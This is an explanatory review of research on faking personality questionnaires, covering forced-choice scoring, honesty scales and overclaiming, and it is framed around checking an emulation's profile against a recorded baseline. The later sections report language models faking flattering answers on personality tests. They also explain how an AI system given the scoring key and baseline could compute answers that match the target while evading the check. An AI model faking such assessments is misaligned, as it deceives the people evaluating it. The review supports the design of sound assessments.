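People can aim at a chosen profile reasonably well. In one experiment, 398 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, completed a 192-item questionnaire for research. Three months later, the researchers invited them to compete for a half-hour job paying $12, roughly twelve times the typical hourly rate on the site. The invitation described perfectionism as critical for selection. About half applied and answered the questionnaire again. The researchers gave the job to everyone who applied, and they had complete data for 189 people.

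The questionnaire covers 24 narrow traits. Perfectionism and diligence, the two that the job seemed to call for, rose by 0.50 and 0.32 standard deviations of the individual changes. The average effect on the other 22 was 0.08, and only seven of them rose significantly. People's rank order also changed more on the two traits. Scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.67 for perfectionism and 0.69 for diligence, compared with an average of 0.83 for the rest. This pattern is visible only in a group, because an assessor reading one person's file would just see two traits that had gone up, which can also happen by chance.

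The applicants faked selectively and by small amounts. Average perfectionism rose only from 3.72 to 3.97 on a five-point scale. Fifty-one people exceeded the researchers' cut-off for clear faking, compared with about nine expected by chance. People who found the job more desirable faked more (a correlation of 0.37). Unexpectedly, people who had scored higher on honesty and humility also faked more, mainly because of the modesty items. Modest people may have rated themselves too low the first time, which left them more room to raise their scores.

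The experiment also gives some support to psychologists who think faking is a good sign. The job was to find errors in transcribed handwriting, and among the 51 fakers, those who described themselves as more perfectionist when applying missed fewer errors (a correlation of −0.34). Among the other participants, perfectionism predicted almost nothing about performance. But the group of fakers was small, and this was the only one of several correlations in that group to reach statistical significance.

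### Playing the librarian, the banker and the nurse

An applicant who knows that an employer wants perfectionists must still decide how much perfectionism to claim and how to answer questions about other traits. To study the harder task of producing a whole profile, psychologists have asked people to answer as applicants for particular jobs.

Furnham (1990), in *Faking Personality Questionnaires*, had 55 London students complete four questionnaires each. They answered one honestly and the other three as ideal applicants for jobs as a librarian, a banker and an advertising executive. The jobs produced very different profiles. On the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into types such as introverts and extraverts, the average extraversion score was 4.7 for students posing as applicants for the librarian job, 17.5 for the banking job and 22.9 for the advertising job, compared with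 15.3 for those who answered honestly.

The profiles were distinct but probably not accurate. Furnham had no real librarians to compare with the students, but points out that the type the students most often produced for a librarian is one that the questionnaire's developers associate with farmers, soldiers and police officers. The students did not agree with each other either, since their answers varied at least as much when they were faking as when they were honest. They complained that the task was difficult, especially for the banker, and seemed to have trouble keeping up a consistent character, although nobody interviewed them afterwards to check.

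Mahar, Cologon and Duck (1995), in *Response strategies when faking personality questionnaires in a vocational selection setting*, had participants answer the Myers-Briggs questionnaire as applicants for psychiatric nursing and compared the results with the profiles of actual psychiatric nurses. The participants failed to imitate the nurses. However, they produced the same personality type when they described what they thought a typical psychiatric nurse was like, so they had imitated their own idea of a nurse quite well, but that idea was inaccurate.

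To compare whole profiles, Mahar and colleagues used Euclidean distance. This takes the difference between two profiles on each scale, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root:

distance = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

An invented example with Big Five T-scores shows why faking good is a poor way to reproduce someone's profile. The third column shows the scores an applicant might get by trying to look impressive, and the last column shows the scores of someone who is average on every trait.

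| Trait | Recorded profile | Faking good | Average on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 55 | 65 | 50 |
| Emotional stability | 48 | 60 | 50 |
| Extraversion | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Agreeableness | 52 | 58 | 50 |
| Openness | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| **Distance from recorded profile** | 0 | 22.5 | 15.3 |

The person with no distinguishing features comes closer than the faker. An emulation that missed every trait by two points would be only 4.5 away.

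More information about a job does not necessarily help people match its ideal profile. Dalen, Stanton and Roberts (2001), in *Faking personality questionnaires in personnel selection*, gave participants a job title, a job description or a specification of the person wanted. All three groups raised only some scales and produced similar profiles, apparently from the same stereotype, but none matched the ideal profile for the job. The researchers call this encouraging for employers. It offers less reassurance about a faker who already has the target scores, because these participants had to infer the scores from ordinary language.

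In Snell's Virginia Tech thesis, participants first gave their own preferences on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire and then played a role with the exact opposite preferences. They produced accurate profiles with relatively little information about the role, although some personality types were better at it than others. The task was probably easier than imitating a nurse or a banker because the questionnaire's own scales defined the role, so participants could match it largely by reversing their usual answers.

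### How role players might give themselves away

The people imitating nurses had mistaken ideas of what nurses are like, but an assessor could detect this only by comparing them with real nurses. A scale that checks for claims of unlikely virtues might miss such imitators, because someone can pose as an introverted librarian without claiming to be impossibly good. Psychologists have cited a 1975 paper by Kroger and Turnbull, which criticised the validity scales of a clinical questionnaire called the MMPI, in arguing that ordinary honesty scales may miss this kind of faking.

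People also fake in different ways. Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler (2025), in *Faking in Self‐Report Personality Scales*, analysed 533 accounts by people who had faked high or low scores on extraversion or on enjoyment of thinking. They identified 22 general behaviours and 13 more specific ones, including playing a role and taking steps to avoid detection. Many people combined several. Because these are self-reports, they may leave out habits the fakers were unaware of. They still suggest that a check designed for one strategy will miss others.

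Furnham thought that people could produce a fully accurate profile only if they knew what the questionnaire measured, which items belonged to which scale and how the scores were calculated. Anyone who knows all this and the target scores can work out suitable answers without any acting ability. For example, they can get a raw conscientiousness score of 34 on a ten-item scale by giving six answers worth three points and four worth four. There are 587,400 different sets of ten answers that add up to 34, so the trait score can match exactly even if most of the individual answers differ from the original person's. Someone building an emulation with access to the baseline and the scoring key would have all the information that the London students lacked.

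### Who is good at hitting a target

A person who fakes by changing every answer may end up further from the profile they wanted. *The “g” in Faking* (Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues, 2018) therefore distinguishes the extent of faking, which is the difference between someone's faked and honest answers, from faking ability, which is how closely the faked answers match the best profile for the job.

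The researchers took their target profiles from O*NET, a US database in which experienced workers use a 16-item questionnaire to rate the personal qualities their occupations need. To get targets for a longer Big Five questionnaire as well, they had 151 people answer both questionnaires honestly and used the results to convert scores on the short one into scores on the longer one. Then 210 other people tried to fake suitable answers for three common jobs on each questionnaire. Crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge, best predicted faking ability. Reasoning ability and skill at recognising emotions also helped, but less. Faking for a job evidently depends a good deal on knowing what the job is like, although workers' ratings only approximate an ideal profile.

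Geiger, Bärwaldt and Wilhelm (2021), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, added a task that demands more precision. They asked 134 people to fake depression on a health questionnaire without also appearing to have another disorder, and then to do the same with somatization disorder, in which psychological distress shows up as physical symptoms. The questionnaire mixed these symptoms with signs of anxiety and anger, and participants lost marks for seeming to have the wrong condition. People who were good at this also tended to be good at faking for jobs. A single general faking ability explained the results best. It was strongly related to the ability to recognise other people's emotions, but that link became small once the researchers allowed for general mental ability.

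### Intelligence and higher scores

Most researchers studying intelligence and faking have asked the simpler question of whether more intelligent people get better scores. *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores in selection situations* (Schilling, Becker and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 studies with 46,265 participants. It compared samples of people who were applying for something, or pretending to, with samples of people who had no such reason to fake. If intelligence helps people fake, more intelligent people should get higher personality scores mainly in the first kind of sample.

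The table gives the correlations between cognitive ability and each trait, and separates selection situations into field studies of real applicants and laboratory studies.

| Trait | No selection | Real applicants | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Emotional stability | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Extraversion | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
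| Openness | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

These correlations are small, even after correcting them upward for imperfect tests and restricted samples. Among real applicants, someone one standard deviation above average in cognitive ability could expect to score less than one T-score point higher on conscientiousness. The relationship is probably stronger in the laboratory because differences in skill matter more when everyone is trying to fake.

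The evidence is also indirect. Fewer than a fifth of the laboratory studies reported a correlation between cognitive ability and faking itself, so Schilling and colleagues inferred it from the scores, which mostly came from different people in different situations. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, which measured faking directly, the correlation was only 0.09 and not significant, although ability did predict faking once the researchers controlled for gender and other characteristics. They found no sign that ability mattered more among people who were keener to get the job.

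Schilling and colleagues expected intelligence to matter more on forced-choice questionnaires, which make people choose between statements instead of rating each one. It did for conscientiousness, where the correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.12 on ordinary rating scales. For emotional stability, the correlation was higher on rating scales. Neither result is very secure, because no trait had more than seven forced-choice samples.

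Intelligence can make fakers easier to detect if they lack the right information. In the experiment with the coaching video, more intelligent people in the uncoached group scored higher on the impression management scale, perhaps because they treated its items as further chances to look good. The coached group showed no such relationship.

These findings suggest that a test taker far more capable than any human participant should be better at working out what a questionnaire measures and which answers fit, but correlations among ordinary people can't show how much better. Only the studies of faking ability tested whether answers matched a chosen profile, and a higher score is not the same as a closer match.

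Information may matter more than ability. Reading two paragraphs about scoring raised conscientiousness scores by 0.48, about the gain that the laboratory correlations would predict from two standard deviations of extra intelligence. This rough comparison suggests that an AI system with the scoring key and the baseline would not need to be unusually clever to reproduce five trait scores. People's failure to impersonate psychiatric nurses is therefore no reason to expect such a system to fail.

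## Choosing a questionnaire format that is harder to fake

An assessor who has only an old job application on file must use the questionnaire the employer chose, but someone recording a new baseline can choose one that is harder to fake. On an ordinary rating scale, people can agree with every flattering statement because they rate each one separately. A forced-choice questionnaire makes them choose between statements instead.

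### Two equally flattering statements

Here is a block from a forced-choice Big Five questionnaire that Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built from IPIP items:

- Get chores done right away.
- Make friends easily.

The first statement measures conscientiousness and the second extraversion. On a rating scale, a person could mark both "Very Accurate". Here they have to choose which describes them better, so claiming to be tidy means passing up a chance to look sociable.

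This only works if the two statements are about equally flattering. Okada and colleagues had two language models rate how desirable each characteristic is in an adult, from 1 to 9. On a sample of 100 adjectives, the models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's. Both of the statements in this block averaged 8.07. If the block had paired "Get chores done right away" with "Keep in the background", which averaged 4.70, anyone trying to impress would have picked the chores. When the statements are matched, neither is obviously the better answer, so it is easiest to pick the true one.

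Matching works for unflattering statements too. Another block pairs "Need a push to get started" (2.78) with "Find it difficult to approach others" (2.83), so the test taker has to admit to one or the other.

Two statements that are equally desirable to adults in general may not be equally desirable for a particular job. Someone applying to be a bookkeeper would probably choose the statement about chores, and someone applying to sell cars would probably choose the one about friends.

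### Why adding up the points goes wrong

The obvious way to score such a questionnaire is to give a point to the trait whose statement the person chose, but this gives everyone the same total. If there are 30 pairs of flattering statements and each of the five traits appears in 12 of them, everyone gets 30 points, an average of six per trait, whatever they choose. Larger blocks have the same problem. In a common version with four statements, the one marked "most like me" earns two points, the one marked "least like me" earns none and the other two earn one each, so every block adds four points to the total.

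Psychologists call scores with a fixed total ipsative, from the Latin *ipse*, "himself", because they compare a person's traits only with that person's other traits. Someone a standard deviation above average on all five traits and someone a standard deviation below average on all five could both get about six points on each trait, because neither has a reason to favour one trait over another. The scores would show the shape of each profile but not its level. An emulation that was less conscientious, less stable, less sociable, less kind and less curious than the original person, all by the same amount, could therefore match the baseline perfectly.

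Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, set out what the fixed total does to research results. If a questionnaire measures k traits whose scores vary equally, the average correlation between them has to be:

−1 / (k − 1)

With five traits, the average correlation between trait scores is −0.25, even if the traits really tend to go together. The covariances between the trait scores and any outside measure must also add up to zero, so if conscientious people do better at work, at least one other trait will seem to make people worse at it. With 30 traits, the average correlation is only about −0.03 and the scores rank people roughly correctly on each trait, but a Big Five questionnaire measures too few traits for that.

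### Working back from choices to traits

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares blame the scoring for these problems, since it treats a comparison as if it were a rating. Their alternative, which Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011) introduced in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, uses an idea that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Each statement has a utility for the person reading it, meaning roughly how strongly it appeals to them as a self-description. Nobody can observe the utility directly, but people choose the statement for which it is higher. The model makes it depend on a trait:

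utility = μ + λ × trait + ε

Here μ is the statement's average utility among all test takers, and the trait is measured in standard deviations from the mean. The loading λ measures how closely the statement is tied to the trait, and is negative for a reverse-scored statement. The last term, ε, is everything else that affects the person's reaction to the statement, which the model treats as random.

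The probability of choosing statement A over statement B follows from the difference between their utilities:

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B + λ_A × trait_A − λ_B × trait_B) / √(ψ²_A + ψ²_B)]

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, and ψ² is the variance of the random part. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chores and friends statements have the same average utility, loadings of 0.8 and random variances of 0.36. Someone one standard deviation above average on conscientiousness and average on extraversion would choose the chores statement about 83% of the time. A computer can work backwards from a person's choices across all the blocks to estimate the trait scores that best explain them. This method, called item response scoring, models how people arrive at each answer instead of adding up points.

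According to the formula, matching works if someone eager to impress adds the same bonus to the utility of every flattering statement, because the bonus cancels out when two such statements are compared. The bonus does not cancel, and matching fails, if they add it only to statements about conscientiousness because the job calls for that trait.

Thurstonian scoring removes the fixed total, so people can score high on every trait and the correlations no longer have to balance out. In simulations by Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, the estimated scores reproduced the true traits well when the questionnaire followed their design guidelines.

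However, the scoring can only recover information that the choices contain. With equal loadings, the chores and friends pair can't distinguish someone high on both traits from someone low on both, since each would choose the chores half the time. Pairing the chores with "Keep in the background" would distinguish them very well, because that statement counts against extraversion and the two traits would then affect the choice in the same direction. If the new statement's loading were −0.8 and everything else stayed the same, the person high on both traits would choose the chores 97% of the time and the person low on both only 3%. But this is also the badly matched pair that anyone could fake, so questionnaire designers have to compromise between pairs that reveal the level of a profile and pairs that resist faking. Statements with different loadings help a little.

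Existing questionnaires vary in how far they have escaped the problem. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples with matched forced-choice and rating-scale questionnaires, found meaningfully lower correlations between traits on the forced-choice versions. Some of that gap may reflect an advantage of forced choice, because people who tend to agree with everything raise the correlations on rating scales.

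### How much faking remains

Published estimates of faking on forced-choice questionnaires range from almost none to more than a standard deviation. The lowest comes from *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019), a meta-analysis that compared scores in low-stakes and high-stakes situations, both real and simulated. Overall, scores were only 0.06 standard deviations higher when the stakes were high. Questionnaires resisted faking better when their statements were balanced for desirability and when the scoring allowed comparisons between people.

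A second meta-analysis, published in 2021, covered 82 samples and separated fully ipsative questionnaires from quasi-ipsative ones, whose totals can vary somewhat from person to person. In its best-known result, people raised their conscientiousness scores by 1.27 on fully ipsative questionnaires and by only 0.49 on quasi-ipsative ones. Those figures come from laboratory studies in which the same people answered honestly and then faked. The other research designs produced different results. All the figures in the table are for conscientiousness and are corrected for measurement error.

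| Research design | Fully ipsative | Quasi-ipsative |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, honest and faking | 1.27 (366 people) | 0.49 (3,332 people) |
| Separate groups, honest and faking | 0.20 (588 people) | 0.64 (5,214 people) |
| Real applicants | 0.15 (912 people) | 0.43 (93,840 people) |

Quasi-ipsative questionnaires did better in only one of the three designs, and the fully ipsative figure in that design comes from six small samples. The meta-analysis concluded that the quasi-ipsative format resists faking best, but for conscientiousness the evidence is too mixed to choose a questionnaire on that basis.

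The results from real applicants help explain why Cao and Drasgow found so little faking. On quasi-ipsative questionnaires, applicants scored 0.43 higher on conscientiousness but 0.24 lower on openness, with smaller differences on the other traits, and the average difference across all five was about 0.04. When people can claim one good quality only by giving up another, gains and losses largely cancel, so the average can be near zero even if they fake a good deal on the trait that matters. Cao and Drasgow also found more inflation on traits that were highly relevant to the job.

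One study of more than 120,000 people may also have pulled their average down. It used a US military questionnaire, which the supposedly honest group took alongside real selection tests without being told it was only for research. If both groups were trying to impress, comparing them would show little faking on any questionnaire.

Before correction for measurement error, the applicants' figure for conscientiousness is 0.35, not far below the 0.45 that Birkeland and colleagues found on personality questionnaires in general. Applicants raised their emotional stability scores by 0.44 in that comparison, but by only 0.05 on quasi-ipsative questionnaires. However, the two sets of results come from different applicants, jobs and questionnaires.

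Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* by using only studies that had tested matched questionnaires in both formats. Average scores rose by 0.41 on forced choice and 0.75 on rating scales. For traits that were desirable in the situation, the increases were 0.61 and 0.99. This is the most useful comparison for someone choosing a format, and it suggests that forced choice removes around 40% of the faking. Forced choice also seems to lose little predictive power, since the two formats had similar validity overall and forced choice did better when people faked.

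Scores from rating scales and forced-choice questionnaires correlated at 0.73 when people answered both honestly. That is high, but well short of what would make the formats interchangeable, so an assessor whose baseline comes from rating scales should not expect the same profile from an emulation tested with forced choice.

*Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality* (2023) argues that the forced-choice format offers no protection against faking. In its simulations, forced-choice items and Likert items (statements with rating scales) gave increasingly similar information about traits, including socially desirable answering, as the number of items grew. But the simulations used a mix of positively and negatively keyed statements, and a block that pairs a virtue with a fault has an obvious best answer. The simulations are a good reason to distrust questionnaires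 whose statements are badly matched in desirability. For well-matched questionnaires, experiments with real people are stronger evidence, and these have found less faking.

### Warning people not to fake

Warnings are cheaper than a new questionnaire and work with any format. A meta-analysis by Moon, Daljeet and colleagues (2025), *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests*, found that warnings reduced faking by 0.31 standard deviations on average, or about three T-score points. The most effective warnings, which were designed to reduce people's ability and opportunity to fake as well as their motivation, reduced it by 0.36. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues' figures imply that switching to forced choice has a similar benefit, 0.34.

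The average probably overstates how well warnings work in real hiring, because they had the least effect in recruitment settings and among people who were not students. Moon and colleagues expect every type of warning to fail in some circumstances.

*Faking Personality Assessment*, a 2025 white paper from the test publisher Hogrefe, includes a sample warning to applicants that posing as the ideal candidate may reduce their chances, that the assessment can detect unusual answer patterns, and that even undetected faking may get them a job that does not suit them. ITB Academic Tests points out that threats of detection may make honest but self-critical people anxious, and that it is false to claim that all faking will be detected. A warning can also distort the profile of someone who never intended to fake, since anxious people may, according to Hogrefe, change honest answers for fear of looking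 deceptive.

Someone recording a baseline for an emulation can give respondents a better reason to be honest by warning them how faking could affect the emulation. If respondents describe themselves as calmer than they are, an accurate emulation may look like a failure, or its builders may "correct" it towards the false description. These risks exist whether or not anyone can detect faking. Nobody has tested such a warning, but it appeals to respondents' own interest in an accurate result, whereas few job applicants share the employer's interest in accuracy.

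### Less flattering wording

Another approach is to rewrite the statements so that agreeing with them sounds neither good nor bad. "Am always prepared" might become "Plan most things in advance" (an invented example), which some people would see as a strength in themselves and others as a fault.

Wood, Anglim and Horwood (2023), in *Less Evaluative Measures of Personality in Job Applicant Contexts*, had 584 people answer a standard IPIP questionnaire and one with less evaluative wording, first with nothing at stake and again several weeks later as if applying for a job. This 2 × 2 design lets the researchers separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the situation. They also asked participants to report objective facts about themselves, such as their university grades, to test how well the scores predicted these facts.

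By some measures, people distorted their answers less on the neutral questionnaire, but by others they did not. The neutral questionnaire's validity fell less when people posed as applicants, but the two questionnaires were about equally valid in that situation. Each trait's scores in the two situations also correlated about equally strongly on both questionnaires, so neutral wording was not noticeably better at keeping people in the same order.

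Wood and colleagues suggest that removing the flattering content may also make the statements slightly less informative. It is hard to describe extreme untidiness neutrally, and ITB Academic Tests warns that very neutral items may be worse at identifying people at the extremes. Those people have the most distinctive profiles, which are the most useful for recognising an emulation. Neutral wording therefore seems a poor choice for a baseline recorded when little is at stake, because it could lose information while preventing little faking.

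### How forced choice holds up against language models

Forced-choice questionnaires might be easier for language models to fake than for people, because the models were trained on a great deal of text about jobs and personality tests. Phillips and Robie (2023) gave four early systems, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper, two personality assessments, one fairly easy for people to fake and one harder. GPT-4 faked better than 99.6% of students on the easier assessment and 91.8% on the harder one. Most of the other systems did at least as well as people on the easier assessment but did worse on the harder one.

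Hogrefe describes a second study in which Phillips and Robie used forced-choice blocks made of whole phrases. These were especially hard for the models to fake, and the models also had trouble with less familiar traits such as integrity. A later experiment, *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025), found that uncoached ChatGPT did not consistently outdo working adults. Much more capable models have since replaced the models tested, so their failures are weak evidence of what a current system could do.

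Okada and colleagues tested the format more directly on nine newer models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and two smaller models from each company. They wrote descriptions of 50 imaginary people with known Big Five profiles, and each model played each person four times. It answered the same 60 statements on rating scales and as 30 matched pairs, and it completed each format once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. For each pair, the model indicated on a seven-point scale how much better one statement fitted than the other. The researchers scored these paired answers with a Thurstonian model.

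On rating scales, all nine models shifted all five traits in the flattering direction, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With forced choice, only four of the 45 were. Some models still faked noticeably, and larger models were not consistently better or worse than smaller ones. In an earlier paper, *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues compared the two formats on six language models and found that forced choice distinguished the models better and depended less on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

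Part of the improvement that Okada and colleagues found may come from what their pairs can't measure. If we read neuroticism as low emotional stability, each of the 30 pairs combines two favourable statements or two unfavourable ones. Like the chores and friends pair, these mostly measure how a person's traits compare with each other, rather than whether all five are high. A model faking favourable answers on rating scales raises all five at once, which is the change such pairs detect worst.

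The researchers checked whether forced choice still measured the traits by correlating the estimated scores with the profiles they had assigned. Most of the correlations were above 0.50, though they were generally lower than on rating scales, perhaps partly because 30 choices provide fewer answers than 60 ratings. This check does not show whether the scores capture a profile's overall level, meaning its average across the five traits. If the traits were independent, scores that contained no information about that level could still correlate at about 0.89 with the true ones.

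Those correlations are also a warning for anyone hoping to use forced choice on an emulation. The models had read a description of someone's personality and, when told to answer honestly as that person, largely reproduced the assigned profile. Matching the statements for desirability did not prevent this. Matching is meant to stop fakers from picking whichever statement looks better, but a faker who already has a profile to aim at doesn't need to know which one that is.

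The recorded profile in the earlier example has a T-score of 55 for conscientiousness and 40 for extraversion. With the loadings used above, a person with those scores would choose the statement about chores over the one about friends about 92% of the time. An AI system fitting an emulation to that profile can do the same calculation for every block, however well matched the statements are. If it also has the person's recorded choices, it can copy them instead.

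## Honesty scales and how often they are wrong

Even a well-designed questionnaire leaves some room for faking, so many include an honesty scale to identify people who fake their answers. Most of these scales use items about unlikely virtues, or about faults so common that hardly anyone can honestly deny them. Someone who keeps claiming the virtues and denying the faults is presumably exaggerating in the rest of the questionnaire too.

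### The main scales

Two of the oldest honesty scales belong to the MMPI (Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory), a clinical questionnaire from the 1940s. Its lie scale lists petty faults, and its subtler defensiveness scale is for detecting people who play down their problems without claiming to be faultless. The Marlowe-Crowne scale, published in 1960, has 33 true-or-false statements about everyday behaviour. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus later developed the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, which has 20 statements measuring impression management and 20 measuring self-deception.

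| Scale | Sample item | Answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| MMPI lie scale | I get angry sometimes | False |
| MMPI defensiveness scale | Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly | False |
| Marlowe-Crowne | I have never intensely disliked anyone | True |
| Paulhus, impression management | I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught | Strong agreement |
| Paulhus, self-deception | I never regret my decisions | Strong agreement |

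People rate Paulhus's statements from 1 to 7. In the usual scoring, only the two most flattering answers earn a point, so each 20-statement half of the inventory gives a score from 0 to 20. Someone who gives "I never regret my decisions" a 5 earns no point, because mild agreement may just be ordinary self-confidence.

One rule of thumb treats a score as high if it is more than one standard deviation above the mean. In a normal distribution, about 16% of people score that high even if all of them are honest. The inventory's retest reliability over five weeks is 0.65 to 0.69, so only about half of the people who scored high the first time would score high again five weeks later.

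### Good people with suspicious scores

People who really do obey the law when nobody is watching get the same point for that item as people who are lying. Salgado (2005), in *Personality and Social Desirability in Organizational Settings*, describes this as a paradox, which McCrae and Costa pointed out in 1983. A person who is truly conscientious, stable and cooperative will also score high on social desirability, and so will seem to have distorted their answers.

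The best-known evidence for this objection comes from Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996), in *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*. They pooled existing research and concluded that social desirability scores partly reflect real differences in emotional stability and conscientiousness. The scores did not predict job performance, success at school or misconduct at work. Hogrefe notes that these scales also overlap with agreeableness, and that people may agree with "I have never stolen anything" because they sincerely see themselves that way or because they endorse the norm.

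A defender of the scales can reply that these correlations prove little if the same person supplied both sets of scores. Someone who exaggerates will claim to be tidy on the conscientiousness items and law-abiding on the honesty scale, so the two will correlate even if the honesty scale measures only exaggeration. Researchers need information from outside the questionnaire to settle this.

One way to check an honesty scale is to ask people who know the test taker. If the scale measures distortion, statistically removing its influence should bring people's descriptions of themselves closer to their friends' descriptions of them. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) report that agreement often dropped considerably instead. This is probably because the scales partly measure how well people actually behave, so removing their influence also removes some accurate information.

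A 2016 meta-analysis by Connelly and Chang compared self-descriptions with other people's descriptions and found that scores on Paulhus's inventory reflected some distortion but, to a greater extent, real personality. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021) object in *Are social desirability scales desirable?* that friends often want to portray the person favourably, so their descriptions could make an exaggerated self-description look accurate.

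Lanz and colleagues tested social desirability scales against behaviour in economic games, such as the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to another. They pooled 41 samples, with 8,980 participants who had played such a game and completed a social desirability scale. They reasoned that people with high scores should share less than others if the scales detect false claims of virtue, and more if they detect real virtue.

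Neither happened. The correlation between the scores and sharing was 0.04, too small to help judge an individual. In the six samples with separate results for the two halves of Paulhus's inventory, it was 0.07 for impression management and 0.03 for self-deception. Lanz and colleagues conclude that the scales measure a mixture of distortion and real traits, and advise researchers and employers to stop using them.

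Their advice is reasonable, but the games are weaker evidence for a mixture than they suggest. If people who exaggerate are neither more nor less generous than everyone else, even a perfect measure of exaggeration would have a correlation of about zero with sharing. The players also had only small or imaginary sums at stake, and far less reason to fake than a job applicant.

One of the studies they include makes a better case. Müller and Moshagen had the same people play the dictator game for hypothetical money and for real money. People with higher impression management scores showed a bigger gap between the two games, which suggests that some of their generosity was for show. But in a separate task that offered a chance to cheat, people with higher scores were less dishonest than others. Both results are hard to explain unless the scale measures some exaggeration and some real honesty.

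The defenders' strongest point is that scores on these scales rise when people have a reason to fake, as the 1999 meta-analysis by Viswesvaran and Ones found. A scale can partly measure real virtue and still help detect faking. Researchers disagree about which scale detects it best. Lanz and colleagues cite studies that favour the Marlowe-Crowne scale and another in which only Paulhus's inventory detected faking.

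An assessor can't separate the two parts of the score using a single set of answers. A second set from the same person, given when nothing was at stake, helps. If the impression management score was high both times, it probably reflects the person's character or habitual way of describing themselves. If it was high only on the job application, faking is more likely.

### Why correcting the scores fails

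Some psychologists have tried to use honesty scales to recover the scores people would have gotten by answering honestly. The usual method is to subtract more points from people who look more suspicious:

corrected score = recorded score − b × (honesty scale score − average honesty scale score)

The slope b is the average number of points the trait score rises for each extra point on the honesty scale.

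Suppose b is 0.4 and three job applicants each have a recorded T-score of 60 for conscientiousness. One is honest and scrupulous, one is faking, and one is faking after being coached to avoid suspicion. The figures are invented, and the honesty scale also uses T-scores.

| Applicant | Honest score | Recorded score | Honesty scale | Corrected score | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and scrupulous | 60 | 60 | 65 | 54 | −6 |
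| Faking | 50 | 60 | 65 | 54 | +4 |
| Faking after coaching | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 | +10 |

The honest applicant's score was exactly right before the correction but is now six points too low, and the coached faker now ranks first. The correction can't distinguish between the first two applicants because their scores are identical. Those two applicants' corrected scores average 54, close to their average honest score of 55, so a correction can look successful for a group while being wrong about everyone in it.

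To test corrections for faking on real answers, researchers need to know the honest scores. *Social Desirability Corrections in Personality Measurement* (Ellingson, Sackett and Hough, 1999) therefore compared honest, faked and corrected scores from the same people. The correction did not bring the faked scores close to the honest ones.

Corrections do not seem to help employers predict performance either. Ones and colleagues found that trait scores predicted job performance about equally well whether or not the influence of social desirability was removed. Hogrefe cites other studies in which corrections made prediction worse.

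A corrected baseline would be a particularly bad standard for an emulation. An accurate emulation of the scrupulous applicant above should score about 60, but an assessor expecting 54 would treat that score as an error. The file should therefore contain the original answers, with the honesty scale score beside them as a reason for caution.

### Asking about things that do not exist

In the overclaiming technique, which Paulhus and his colleagues introduced in its modern form in 2003, people rate how familiar they are with a list of names or terms, most of them real and a few invented. A list of historical events might include the eruption of Vesuvius and the fictitious "Troisdorf catastrophe". The technique relies on the fact that nobody can truthfully claim to know about an event that never happened. The questionnaire looks like a test of knowledge, and people usually don't know that some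 items are invented.

The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which was developed to describe how well people distinguish signals from noise. It uses two proportions: the share of real items a person claims to know (H) and the share of bogus items they claim to know (F). The function z converts each proportion into a position on the normal distribution, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is about 1.28:

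accuracy = z(H) − z(F)

overclaiming = [z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Take three invented people:

| Person | Real items claimed | Bogus items claimed | Accuracy | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Boastful | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Expert | 99% | 10% | 3.61 | 0.52 |

The boastful person claims more real items than the candid one but is less accurate. Because the formula also counts claims about real items, the expert's overclaiming score is almost as high as the boastful person's, even though the expert claims no more bogus items than the candid person. This may partly explain why, as Hogrefe reports, people with more cognitive ability tend to have higher overclaiming scores. Some researchers avoid this problem by counting only the bogus items.

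Early studies gave conflicting results on whether overclaiming was related to faking. In one, people completed an academic overclaiming questionnaire as part of a pretend university application, and those who overclaimed also faked. In another, people applied for a pretend job in a shop but again answered questions about academic subjects, and there was almost no relationship. Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019), in *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, thought the subject matter explained the difference, because someone who wants a shop job has little reason to pretend to know about academic subjects.

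The researchers gave a questionnaire about firefighting to 519 people applying to be firefighters in Western Australia. Applicants who overclaimed more also scored higher on a social desirability scale (a correlation of 0.24) and gave more extreme answers to the personality questionnaire (0.23). Among the 134 who reached the interview, those who overclaimed more also did more to promote themselves and flatter the interviewers (0.21). These correlations are small, and they are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't know who was faking. An applicant who had read a lot about firefighting could also get a high overclaiming score, as the expert did in the example.

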